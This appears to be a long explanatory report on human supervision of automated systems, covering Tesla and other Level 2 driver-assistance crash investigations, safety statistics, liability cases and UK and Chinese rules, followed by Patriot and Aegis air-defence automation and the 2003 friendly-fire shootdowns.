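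Of the 14 systems in IIHS's first safeguard ratings, only Super Cruise and Tesla's two switched off in this way. IIHS marked them down because it thinks switching off discourages drivers from taking part. The argument for switching off completely is that it avoids confusion about who is steering, but it may not do so in practice, because most owners of the Tesla and GM systems believed theirs stayed on.

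That finding comes from *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 1,260 American owners of Tesla, GM, Ford and Nissan or Infiniti cars who used partial automation at least sometimes. They watched three videos filmed from a car like their own with the system running, and said what they would do. In one, the motorway was clear. In another, the car overtook a pickup whose trailer was touching the lane line. In the third, the pickup and trailer first veered in and out of their lane.

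The table compares owners of the cooperative systems (Ford and Nissan) with the others, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Scenario | Would steer to one side of the lane | Would keep both hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 36% more likely (3 to 77) | No clear difference |
| Trailer on the lane line | 26% more likely (8 to 45) | 40% less likely (9 to 61) |
| Trailer weaving | 29% more likely (12 to 46) | 48% less likely (22 to 67) |

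The differences in the last column are small in absolute terms, though large in relative terms. With the weaving trailer, about 10% of Tesla and GM owners would have kept their hands off the wheel, compared with about 5% of Ford and Nissan owners. The steering figures were further apart, at 33% for Tesla and GM owners and roughly 43% for Ford and Nissan owners.

Mueller and colleagues controlled for how often owners normally drove hands-free and how they said they would steer without the system. But Tesla buyers may differ from Nissan buyers in other ways, and owners may not steer as they say they would. Mueller's explanation is that drivers become reluctant to steer if they have to keep switching the system back on. This is plausible, since having to do so could shape habits even in owners who do not know how their system works.

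The cooperative systems accept a driver's corrections, but this is still far from continuous sharing. They let the driver steer but do not require it, and some resist so strongly that drivers complain of fighting the wheel. There is also little steering to share on a straight motorway.

### Fatigue, after-effects and comfort

Shared steering requires the driver to hold the wheel for the whole trip. The motor reduces the effort when it steers the same way as the driver, as Wang and colleagues found, but adds to it when it steers against them. De Winter cites a study in which Volvo's Pilot Assist increased drivers' workload compared with manual driving, and attributes this partly to having to monitor status lights and warnings to hold the wheel. A driver on a long, straight road could be bored and still have to keep both arms up.

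A driver who gets used to a wheel that guides them may also steer worse when the guidance stops, at least for a while. In studies of how people learn movements, physically guiding them often fails to help and can hinder learning. De Winter suspects that moving back and forth between a guided and an unguided wheel could be worse for skills than trading control, but he has no long-term data to support this, and Abbink has none to refute it. One possible remedy is to reduce the guidance gradually. *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025) describes a system that teaches racing skills and can range from full automation to letting the learner steer alone.

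Comfort may be the largest obstacle to shared steering. In each of Mueller and colleagues' four groups of owners, 66% to 76% preferred to let the system steer, and only 13% to 18% preferred to be involved. Yet owners who believed that their system kept working while they steered liked its response more than those who thought it switched off. IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* also reports that drivers seem to prefer features that require them to stay engaged. People may like being able to steer without wanting to be forced to. Few manufacturers are likely to require continuous steering unless regulations or safety ratings push them all to do it, because they would have to give up hands-free driving while their rivals kept selling it.

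## Crash investigations, safety records and legal responsibility

Some Level 2 cars will crash while their drivers are not supervising them, and somebody then has to decide how much of the failure was due to the driver and how much to the car's design. In the United States, the NTSB investigates individual crashes and recommends changes, while NHTSA looks for defects across whole models and can order recalls. The two agencies at first drew different conclusions about Tesla.

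### The first fatal Autopilot crashes

In May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove under the trailer of a lorry crossing the road near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. Neither he nor the car braked. Tesla had not designed Autopilot to respond to crossing traffic and told owners to use it only on motorways, but the software let them switch it on elsewhere.

NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect, and noted that Autopilot required the driver's full attention. Later that year, the NTSB blamed the lorry driver for failing to give way and the Tesla driver for relying too much on the automation. It also listed Tesla's design as a contributing factor, because the design let the driver disengage for so long and use Autopilot on a road it was not meant for. The NTSB asked six carmakers to restrict their systems to suitable roads and to monitor drivers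 better. By early 2020, all but Tesla had replied.

In March 2018, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot in Mountain View, California, steered out of its lane into the triangle of road before a motorway exit. It sped up to about 71 mph and hit the end of a concrete barrier, killing the driver. A game was running on his phone. The NTSB attributed the crash to Autopilot's steering error and the driver's failure to respond, and listed Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor.

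The car detected the driver's hands on the steering wheel for 34 of the last 60 seconds before the crash, but not during the final six. By that measure he was far more engaged than the Williston driver, whose hands were detected about 1% of the time. He had also told his family that the car had steered towards the same spot before, and its records showed that he had corrected it on earlier occasions. A driver who knows about a fault can evidently still fail to be watching when it recurs.

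A crash in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019 closely resembled the one in Williston. Another Tesla on Autopilot drove under a crossing lorry, killing the Tesla's driver, but this time the driver had switched Autopilot on only about ten seconds earlier. That is hardly long enough for boredom to develop, so if he was relying on the car, as the NTSB concluded, he had probably formed the habit on earlier trips.

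The evidence for overreliance is stronger in the Williston and Mountain View cases than in Delray Beach. In the first two, investigators learned something about the driver's behaviour before the crash from the steering data and the phone record. In Delray Beach, they had little besides a few seconds in which the car detected no hands on the wheel and the lack of any reaction from the driver.

### The 2023 recall

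NHTSA opened a new investigation in 2021, after several Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. It ended in December 2023 with a recall of about 2 million cars, which Claims Journal describes as nearly all the Teslas on American roads. Tesla did not accept NHTSA's analysis but agreed to update the software. The update made warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers switched Autopilot on, and suspended Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings.

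When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it said foreseeable misuse had apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. It also described a gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what the system could do. These findings were much closer to the NTSB's view than NHTSA's 2017 conclusion had been.

At the same time, NHTSA opened another investigation into whether the recall had worked. The agency knew of 20 crashes involving updated cars, and its preliminary tests had also raised concerns. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse that part.

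The update could have prevented other crashes, so the twenty crashes do not prove that it failed. Videos of sleeping Tesla drivers posted since the update show that some people can still get past the safeguards, but not whether fewer do. The recall's effect remains uncertain without a comparison of warnings, lapses and crashes per Autopilot mile in the same cars before and after the update. Tesla has the telemetry for much of this comparison.

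### Two investigations of Full Self-Driving

NHTSA has also opened two investigations of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's system for city streets and motorways. News reports sometimes describe them as one investigation.

| | Poor visibility | Traffic violations |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | October 2024 | October 2025 |
| Cars covered | 2.4 million at first, now 3.2 million | 2.9 million |
| Main concern | FSD may not notice that its cameras cannot see well, or may warn too late | FSD has broken traffic laws |
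| Incidents | Nine crashes, one of them fatal | 58 incidents, including more than a dozen crashes and fires |
| Stage | Upgraded to an engineering analysis in March 2026 | Preliminary evaluation |

An engineering analysis is the more detailed stage that usually comes before NHTSA decides whether to seek a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) explains the upgrade. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021, which left FSD dependent on cameras. It added software to detect when glare, dust or fog had degraded the picture and to warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software missed common conditions of this kind or alerted the driver only immediately before impact.

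Tesla began work on an improved version in June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the improvement might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the new version or which cars had it.

These failures come with little or no warning. A driver who has seen the car warn about glare before may take the absence of a warning to mean that the cameras are working.

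ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) gives the count of traffic violations and reports that the incidents led to nearly two dozen injuries. Over the past decade, NHTSA has also opened 46 special investigations of individual crashes involving Teslas with driver assistance. More than a dozen of those crashes were fatal.

### The death in Katy, Texas

One of those special investigations concerns the death of Marta Avila, 76, on 19 June 2026. A Tesla Model 3 in Katy, near Houston, failed to turn at the end of a residential street and crashed into her home. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged FSD but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone.

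The Straits Times' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (2026) reports that Tesla's head of self-driving gave a similar account within days and said the driver was still pressing the accelerator after the impact. The driver told the sheriff's office that he had been using the automated system. Both accounts can be true, because a driver can switch a system on and then override part of it.

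Police arrested the driver for manslaughter on 1 July, and Avila's family is suing Tesla, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026). By mid-July, the driver had not entered a plea and the NTSB had not determined a cause. Both the NTSB and NHTSA were still investigating.

On the evidence so far, the crash is a poor example of automation complacency. Complacency would better explain a driver failing to act than a driver holding down the accelerator. The driver may have pressed the wrong pedal or misunderstood what the car would still do. Investigators will also need to establish whether the car was still steering, and whether it should have limited its speed on a street that was about to end.

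### Why Tesla reports most of the crashes

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use in the 30 seconds before the crash. The order covers crashes in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs towing, or the car hits a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user.

By the end of 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 crashes, about 85% of the total, according to the NTSB. The next highest carmaker had reported 99, and nine had reported fewer than ten each. Much of the difference comes from how companies learn about crashes. Tesla's cars transmit crash data automatically, which was the source of 83% of its reports. Ford's data programmes did not include airbag deployments, and the company learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month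 later, when investigators asked about it. The NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many crashes.

Automatic reporting may not explain the whole gap. The other 17% of Tesla's reports amount to about 415 crashes, still four times the next company's total, and some of the automatically detected crashes would have become known anyway. Tesla owners may use their systems for more miles, or the cars may crash more often per mile. Researchers cannot use the database to distinguish between these explanations because NHTSA does not require companies to report mileage.

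Tesla's crash reports are probably incomplete. NHTSA found that limitations in how the company labelled its data could have led it to under-report FSD crashes, and in 2025 the agency opened an investigation into late reporting. A severe crash can also destroy the equipment that transmits the data. Senator Markey's office says Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts the details of such crashes as confidential business information. NHTSA's crash database is useful for finding crashes that deserve investigation, but not for ranking manufacturers.

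### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

A fairer test compares cars that have Level 2 with similar cars that have only automatic emergency braking and lane departure prevention.

Cicchino (2024) made this comparison in *Convenience or safety system?*, using police-reported crashes in 17 American states. The study covered Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 and BMW and Mini models from 2013 to 2017, and counted only the kinds of crash that partial automation might prevent. On motorways, Rogues with automatic braking had 49% fewer rear-end crashes per mile than Rogues without it.

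The table shows the apparent added effect of partial automation. A ratio of 0.74 means a crash rate 26% lower than in cars with only the crash avoidance features. The brackets contain the 95% confidence intervals.

| Cars and crash type | Motorways | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, rear-end | 0.74 (0.55 to 1.00) | 0.57 (0.41 to 0.80) |
| Nissan, lane departure | 0.75 (0.56 to 1.00) | 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93) |
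| BMW and Mini, lane departure | 0.89 (0.68 to 1.17) | No significant difference |

Cars with Nissan's system had about a quarter fewer of these crashes on motorways. The difference was at least as large on slow roads, where drivers rarely use the system and its lane centering works only behind another vehicle, so something else about the cars or their owners must account for much of the difference.

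Better headlights are one possible explanation. Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have them, and they reduce single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15% (IIHS, 2024). The lane departure gap on motorways was indeed larger in the dark, at 43%. Headlights alone seem unlikely to explain a gap that big, so it may also be that cautious buyers chose the more expensive package.

The slow-road ratio gives a rough estimate of these hidden differences. Dividing the motorway ratio for rear-end crashes by it gives 0.74 ÷ 0.57, or about 1.3, which would mean that the system made rear-end crashes on motorways more common. However, if the two estimates are independent, the interval runs from about 0.8 to 2.0, so the data are compatible with a modest benefit, no effect or real harm.

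Drivers use Level 2 systems only occasionally, which makes any effect on crashes hard to detect. In an earlier Volvo trial that Cicchino cites, drivers used Level 2 for an average of 8% to 20% of their motorway miles, depending on the version. Even if a system halved crashes while it was on, using it for 20% of miles would lower the overall crash rate by only 10%. The potential benefit is also limited because only 6% of police-reported crashes in 2021 were of the relevant types and happened on interstate motorways.

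Insurance data show a similar pattern. Nissans with automatic braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property, and partial automation brought no further reduction. For BMWs, the reduction was 13% with basic automatic braking and 25% with adaptive cruise control added, but the cars with cruise control also had better braking sensors. Adding lane centering again made no significant difference. Claims include many parking knocks, which would make a benefit confined to motorways harder to detect. Neither data set shows whether the system was on.

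Newer evidence supports the case for crash avoidance features, though it does not cover Level 2. Claims Journal's *HLDI* (2026) reports that insurance claims for Mazdas from 2015 to 2023 fell as the cars gained more of these features. The largest added reductions came with front braking that detects pedestrians and with automatic braking in reverse, according to IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features*.

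Automatic braking is also likely to improve. From September 2029, an American standard will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph, including in the dark, and to begin braking at up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculates that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit a stopped vehicle at about 39 mph if it braked as early as a car at 62 mph must. That would reduce the risk of a serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%. As these features improve, partial automation will have fewer crashes left to prevent.

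The Nissan and BMW systems were early designs that required hands on the wheel, and newer ones may do better. For now, there is good evidence that automatic braking prevents crashes, but no convincing independent evidence that Level 2 systems prevent more.

### Tesla's safety figures

Electrek reports Tesla's claim that cars using FSD travel 5.3 million miles between major collisions, compared with 660,000 for the average American driver. The two figures cover different kinds of crashes and different cars, so the eightfold difference is not a reliable measure of FSD's safety.

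| Difference | Likely effect on FSD's apparent advantage |
|---|---|
| Tesla counts its own crashes by airbag deployment, but the American average includes crashes in which any passenger vehicle needed towing | Overstates it |
| The average American car is much older than a Tesla and has fewer safety features | Overstates it |
| Tesla counts a crash only if FSD was on within the last five seconds, while NHTSA uses 30 | Overstates it |
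| Badly damaged cars may transmit no data | Overstates it |
| Police never hear about many ordinary crashes | Understates it |

The first four points appear in the June letter from Senators Markey and Blumenthal, which relies partly on a Reuters investigation. Tesla defends the towing data as the closest match in severity and points out that many crashes go unreported. The senators reply that federal data include a separate category for airbag deployments. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman calls the company's headline claims "marketing puffery".

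Tesla considers comparisons within its own fleet more reliable, and they remove some of these problems. In its submission to European regulators, Tesla compared Teslas using FSD with Teslas driven manually with crash avoidance features on. With FSD, major collisions were 69% less frequent on main urban and regional roads, 50% less frequent on smaller connecting roads and 40% less frequent on local streets.

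These figures deserve more weight than the eightfold claim, but they do not control for weather, traffic density or time of day. Suppose, for example, that a car crashes once per million miles in good conditions and four times per million miles in bad conditions, whether FSD is on or off. If drivers do 95% of their FSD miles in good conditions but only 70% of their manual miles, FSD will average 1.15 crashes per million miles and manual driving 1.9, so FSD will appear 39% safer even though it prevents no crashes.

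Drivers' choices about when to use the system could therefore explain a difference like the one on local streets. Those choices would have to skew the results much more to explain the 69% difference, so it is better evidence of a real benefit, though not proof. All these figures measure FSD with a supervising driver, not the software alone.

Tesla also reports that its engineers drove 793,000 miles with FSD in eight European countries without a collision caused by the system. Under the same rule for rare events as before, that record is compatible with a rate of one collision every 264,000 miles, which would be two and a half times the rate of major collisions that Tesla attributes to the average American driver. The test is encouraging, but it is too short to establish much about serious crashes, and trained drivers were supervising.

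Tesla could settle much of the dispute by giving independent researchers its crash and mileage data, broken down by road, weather and time of day. The senators want NHTSA to require companies to disclose mileage and the methods behind their safety claims.

### Who answers for a Level 2 car

At Level 2, the driver is responsible for driving even while the car steers. Tesla's European submission calls the SAE level "fundamentally a delineation of responsibility" and stresses that it depends on what the manufacturer intends, not on what the technology can do. A company can therefore make its system much more capable and still leave all supervision to the driver by continuing to call it Level 2.

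The level of automation does not decide every legal question, however. A driver can be at fault for failing to watch the road while the manufacturer is also liable for selling a defective product. Criminal cases have so far focused on drivers. In 2023, a California court sentenced a man to probation after his Tesla, on Autopilot, ran a red light and killed two people. In the Tempe case, prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber.

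The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in a complex automated system may absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France Flight 447. In both cases, public accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes over the design that had shaped them.

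The idea fits Level 2 well because the driver has full responsibility but little to do until something goes wrong. But it does not show that blaming the driver is always unfair. Someone who answers emails at 70 mph or hangs a weight on the wheel has made a choice. The useful test is how much control the driver realistically had. It would excuse a driver who had half a second to correct a sudden swerve, but not one who was watching a film and had ten seconds to notice a stopped car.

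### Benavides v. Tesla

In August 2025, an American jury divided the blame for a 2019 crash between the driver and Tesla. George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone. While he bent to look for it, the car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

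The jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.6 million. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists that share as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, so most of the $243 million total does not depend on Tesla's one-third share of responsibility.

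In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla has appealed to the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending.

Several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July. The Chamber argues that the verdict would create a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation, which campaigns for limits on liability, says in *Benavides v. Telsa, Inc* (2026) that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase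 Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation, that limit would be about $128 million.

California juries sided with Tesla in two Autopilot trials in 2023, and other families have settled, so this one verdict does not establish a general rule. It does show that a jury can hold a driver mainly responsible and still make the manufacturer pay. If the appeals court upholds the verdict, carmakers will have a strong financial reason to restrict where their systems work and to monitor drivers more closely.

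### Warnings and foreseeable misuse

Tesla maintains that driver error, not the car's design, caused the Key Largo crash, according to CBT News' *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash*. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and he knew he was supposed to be watching the road.

Carmakers can reasonably argue that, in general, they should not be liable for a driver's carelessness. They tell drivers to stay attentive, in the manual and on the screen, and the driver can take over at any moment. Nobody expects a manufacturer of ordinary cars to pay for a crash caused by a driver texting at the wheel. If companies had to pay for every customer's carelessness, they might withdraw useful features or charge much more for them, and drivers would have less reason to be careful.

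The argument against relying on warnings is that manufacturers should design for the mistakes they can predict. In a letter about sleeping Tesla drivers, Representative Krishnamoorthi asked for "adequate safeguards to prevent foreseeable misuse". Makers of industrial presses fit guards as well as warning labels because they know tired workers will sometimes reach in. Inattention at Level 2 is at least as predictable. Psychologists described the problem decades ago, and the NTSB told Tesla about it in 2017. The bystanders in Key Largo had also never seen or agreed to Tesla's warnings.

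The two sides disagree most about whether a warning is enough to keep drivers attentive. The evidence is against relying on one. In Volvo's track experiments, more than a quarter of the drivers hit an obstacle despite instructions and reminders. Drivers who know their duty from a warning are not thereby able to watch a reliable machine for hours.

This does not make manufacturers liable for every lapse. A reasonable test is whether a practical design change would probably have prevented the crash. Tesla allowed Autopilot to work on the road in Key Largo although it intended the system for motorways, and other companies already used maps to keep their hands-free systems off unsuitable roads. A company has a much better defence if it restricted the system, monitored the driver's eyes and slowed the car when warnings failed, and the driver deliberately defeated these safeguards.

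### Britain's dividing line

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to prevent manufacturers from leaving drivers with responsibility for a car that is supposed to drive itself. A car counts as driving itself only if nobody needs to control it or monitor it so that they can intervene immediately. It must also drive as safely as a careful and competent human driver. A company has to get authorisation for each such car and take responsibility for how it drives.

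| Situation | Who answers for the way the car drives |
|---|---|
| The person must monitor the car, as at Level 2 | The driver |
| An authorised system is driving and a person is ready to take over on request | The authorised company |
| The car has asked the person to take over and the time allowed has run out | The person |
| The car needs nobody ready to take over | The authorised company and a licensed operator |

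A person in the second situation cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives, but is still responsible for matters such as insurance. Under an earlier law, passed in 2018, the insurer compensates victims if an insured car was driving itself, and can then seek the money from the manufacturer. Victims do not have to prove a software defect first.

The line is clear, but it helps Level 2 drivers very little, because they remain responsible however much of the driving the car does. The Act protects them mainly by banning marketing that could make people think a car can drive itself when it cannot. The third row will also be hard to apply, because a driver may have taken the wheel in time without yet understanding the traffic. The government plans to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

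### China after the Xiaomi crash

China still holds the driver of a Level 2 car responsible, but it has imposed more duties on manufacturers. On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 km/h with driver assistance on when it approached roadworks that closed its lane on a motorway in Anhui province. By Xiaomi's account, the car warned of an obstacle and began to slow, and the driver took over about a second later. The car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h, two to four seconds after the warning, killing three university students.

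The driver responded faster than most people do in takeover experiments, but she had so little time left that her chances of avoiding a crash depended on having noticed the roadworks before the car detected them.

Within three weeks, China's industry ministry called in carmakers and told them to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" in advertisements for driver assistance. It also restricted testing unfinished software on customers and tightened its control over remote updates. In September 2025, Xiaomi recalled nearly 117,000 SU7s to improve how their motorway assistance recognised and responded to unusual hazards. The binding safety standards that take effect in January 2027 will go further by setting requirements for the system itself as well as for how carmakers describe it.

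## Weapons supervised by a person

Military crews were supervising usually reliable automated systems long before anyone could buy a Level 2 car. In January 1984 the US Army fielded Patriot, a missile system that can detect, select and shoot down aircraft and missiles without a person's approval. Patriot crews have a harder job than drivers in one respect. A driver who brakes unnecessarily usually does little harm, but a crew that wrongly stops the system may let a missile through, and one that wrongly lets it fire may kill its own side's pilots.

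### The operator's role

Discussions of automated weapons usually describe the operator's role by its relation to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and firing. An operator in the loop has to approve each attack. An operator on the loop can stop an attack that the weapon would otherwise carry out. An operator out of the loop has no part in the attack after activating the weapon.

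*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that governs these weapons, uses different names based on who selects the target.

| Operator's role | Name in the directive | What the weapon does | Closest arrangement in a car |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Semi-autonomous | Attacks only targets that an operator has selected | The car proposes a lane change and waits for the driver to agree |
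| On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous | Selects and attacks targets unless the operator intervenes | Level 2 |
| Out of the loop | Autonomous, without supervision | Selects and attacks targets with nobody able to intervene | Level 4 |

The on-the-loop role resembles Level 2 because the machine acts while a person watches, and the person's inaction counts as consent. The directive also has a rule that resembles Level 3. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and if it cannot, it must break off or request more input from the operator.

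A homing missile counts as semi-autonomous if an operator chose its target, even if nobody can recall it after launch. The target may be a group, such as a particular formation of tanks. A type of tank is too broad, so a weapon that searches an area for any tank of one model is autonomous.

Like the SAE levels, these roles describe what the person is supposed to do. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) writes in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* that an operator on the loop needs to understand the situation, have enough time to intervene and have a means to do so. Designers can easily provide an abort button, but understanding and time are much harder to guarantee. The ICRC also warns of a "moral buffer", the sense of distance from an attack that a machine can give its operator.

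### An air-defence engagement

A Patriot unit has a radar, several launchers and a control station where the crew works. A battalion headquarters coordinates several units, and an air force authority normally gives permission to fire. The table shows one engagement, using the decision cycle in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years.

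| Step | System | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and classify | Radar finds an object, and software labels it from its speed, position, radio emissions and reply to an electronic query | May assign the identity by hand instead |
| Understand | Displays the object as a track on a screen | Adds outside information, such as where friendly aircraft are flying |
| Judge | Ranks the threats | Applies the rules on what it may attack |
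| Decide | In semi-automatic mode, waits for approval; in automatic mode, fires unless stopped | Approves the attack or stops it |
| Fire | Guides a missile to the target | Can still abort the missile in flight |

Switching from semi-automatic to automatic mode moves the operator from in the loop to on the loop, even though everything else on the screen can stay the same.

The time available depends mainly on how fast the target is approaching. In simplified form:

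*t* = (*R* − *r*) / *v* − *r* / *w* − *c*

Here *R* is the distance at which the radar detects the target, *r* is the shortest safe interception distance, *v* is the target's speed, *w* is the interceptor's average speed and *c* is the time the software takes to classify the target. Suppose, with invented figures, that the radar detects a target 90 km away, the interceptor averages 1 km a second and must hit the target at least 15 km away, and classification takes ten seconds.

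| Target | Reaches 15 km after | Interceptor's flight | Classification | Left for the crew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile at 1.5 km/s | 50 s | 15 s | 10 s | 25 s |
| Aircraft at 0.25 km/s | 300 s | 15 s | 10 s | 275 s |

If five missiles arrive together, the crew has five seconds for each. Hawley therefore accepts that a mass missile attack requires a high degree of automation, and warns that operators who supervise too closely could be overwhelmed. But a crew facing an aircraft may have minutes to question the software's classification. If the software labels the aircraft a missile, the crew may think it has only seconds and not take the time it needs to discover the error.

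### How the army came to trust automatic mode

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system built to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there in a nuclear war would have been a genuine target. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft, civilian flights and enemy missiles may all be present. Hawley calls Patriot's software "brittle" because it could not reliably handle ambiguous cases. Automatic mode was also nearly all-or-nothing, with few points where an operator could influence the system.

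The army at first instructed crews not to use Patriot's automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot had to engage Iraqi Scud missiles too quickly for a person to control each step. The army was confident in the system after the war, although outside scientists soon disputed how many Scuds it had hit. There had also been reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning the army against relying on automatic mode, but he says his arguments had no effect. Over the following years, the army used less experienced crews and trained them less. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites army guidance from 2002 that made automatic engagement the default.

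### The shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The unit was allowed to defend itself against such missiles without outside permission. A British inquiry found that the Tornado had not answered the electronic identification query and that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

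Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed an attack on a wrongly identified track. This probably describes the Tornado shootdown, since Hawley reports that the other one happened in automatic mode. If so, requiring a person's approval did not prevent the shootdown, because that person relied on the wrong identification.

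Commanders then wanted another check before Patriot fired, so they put the launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. Nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the units below to "bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. But the units were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor searched for the ballistic missile, found a US Navy F-18 instead and killed its pilot.

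The director either did not know the units' mode or forgot it under pressure. Drivers make the same kind of mistake when they lose track of what the car is handling, but the safeguard made this one more dangerous. The director meant only to prepare a launcher by making it ready, but doing so now also allowed it to fire.

An army board recommended formally reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and a product of hindsight. He believed the crews in both shootdowns did what the army had trained them to do. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2005 review in which the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, also blamed Patriot's displays, software and operating rules. They quote criticism of training that emphasised "rote drills" over judgement, and of a culture of reacting quickly and trusting the system.

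Hawley counts 11 engagements of supposed ballistic missiles during the invasion, two of which hit friendly aircraft. Eleven engagements are too few to estimate how often this would happen, since they are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 2% to 52%, even if treated as independent trials. The count also leaves out every friendly aircraft that Patriot tracked and correctly ignored. The cases are more useful for showing how the errors occurred than how common they were.

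Hawley is not a neutral witness, since the shootdowns vindicated his own warning. But he wrote it 11 years before the shootdowns, and he says a senior specialist on the army's investigation told him that it had predicted everything that went wrong. He also says psychologists can predict the kinds of error people will make with an automated system, but not when or how often.

After the second shootdown, the air force withdrew Patriot's authority to fire even in self-defence. This prevented another mistaken launch but made the system nearly useless against ballistic missiles, which could arrive before the crew had permission to fire. Fortunately, no more ballistic missiles came. The army later added checks before firing and taught crews to question the system's classifications. In 2017, however, Hawley wrote that training was still too short, that operators moved on before becoming expert,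 and that tests of new software still produced similar errors when events differed from the planned scenario.

He says such systems are stuck in a "dangerous middle ground", a phrase from the designer Donald Norman. They still need a person at critical moments but give that person little chance to stay ready. The idea is very close to Smith's mushy middle.

### Patriot and Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis system does much the same job from warships, and it too can fire without approval if its crew allows it. Kahn and colleagues compare the two because the technology is similar but the services have used it differently.

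| | Army with Patriot, around 2003 | Navy with Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Use of automation | Automatic engagement by default | Preference for human decisions |
| Identifying a track | Crew inclined to accept the system's label | Several qualified sailors, who can do it by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode |
| Training | Rote drills and fast reactions | Stresses that equipment can fail and that sailors are responsible |
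| Main disaster | Crews acted on false classifications | Crew misread correct information |

The automation also differs, which may matter. An Aegis crew can switch on separate sets of rules, called doctrines, for querying aircraft, identifying them, removing false tracks from the screen and firing, so it can automate one task without automating the rest. The query rules apply only within a chosen area. These options give the crew more of the intermediate control that Hawley found missing from Patriot.

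Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation's training and rules strongly influence how far its people rely on a machine. The Patriot evidence supports this, because the army's confidence appears in both its written guidance and its crews' actions. The comparison with the navy is weaker, because it rests on very few accidents, 15 years apart, and a ship at sea faces different traffic from a battery on land.

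Distrusting a machine does not necessarily make people slower to fire. A 1991 navy training manual warned sailors that the equipment for querying aircraft might be faulty. It advised them to gather information from as many other units as possible, but to assume the aircraft was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply came.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system worked correctly and identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing after take-off. But the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending, as if to attack, and the captain ordered two missiles fired.

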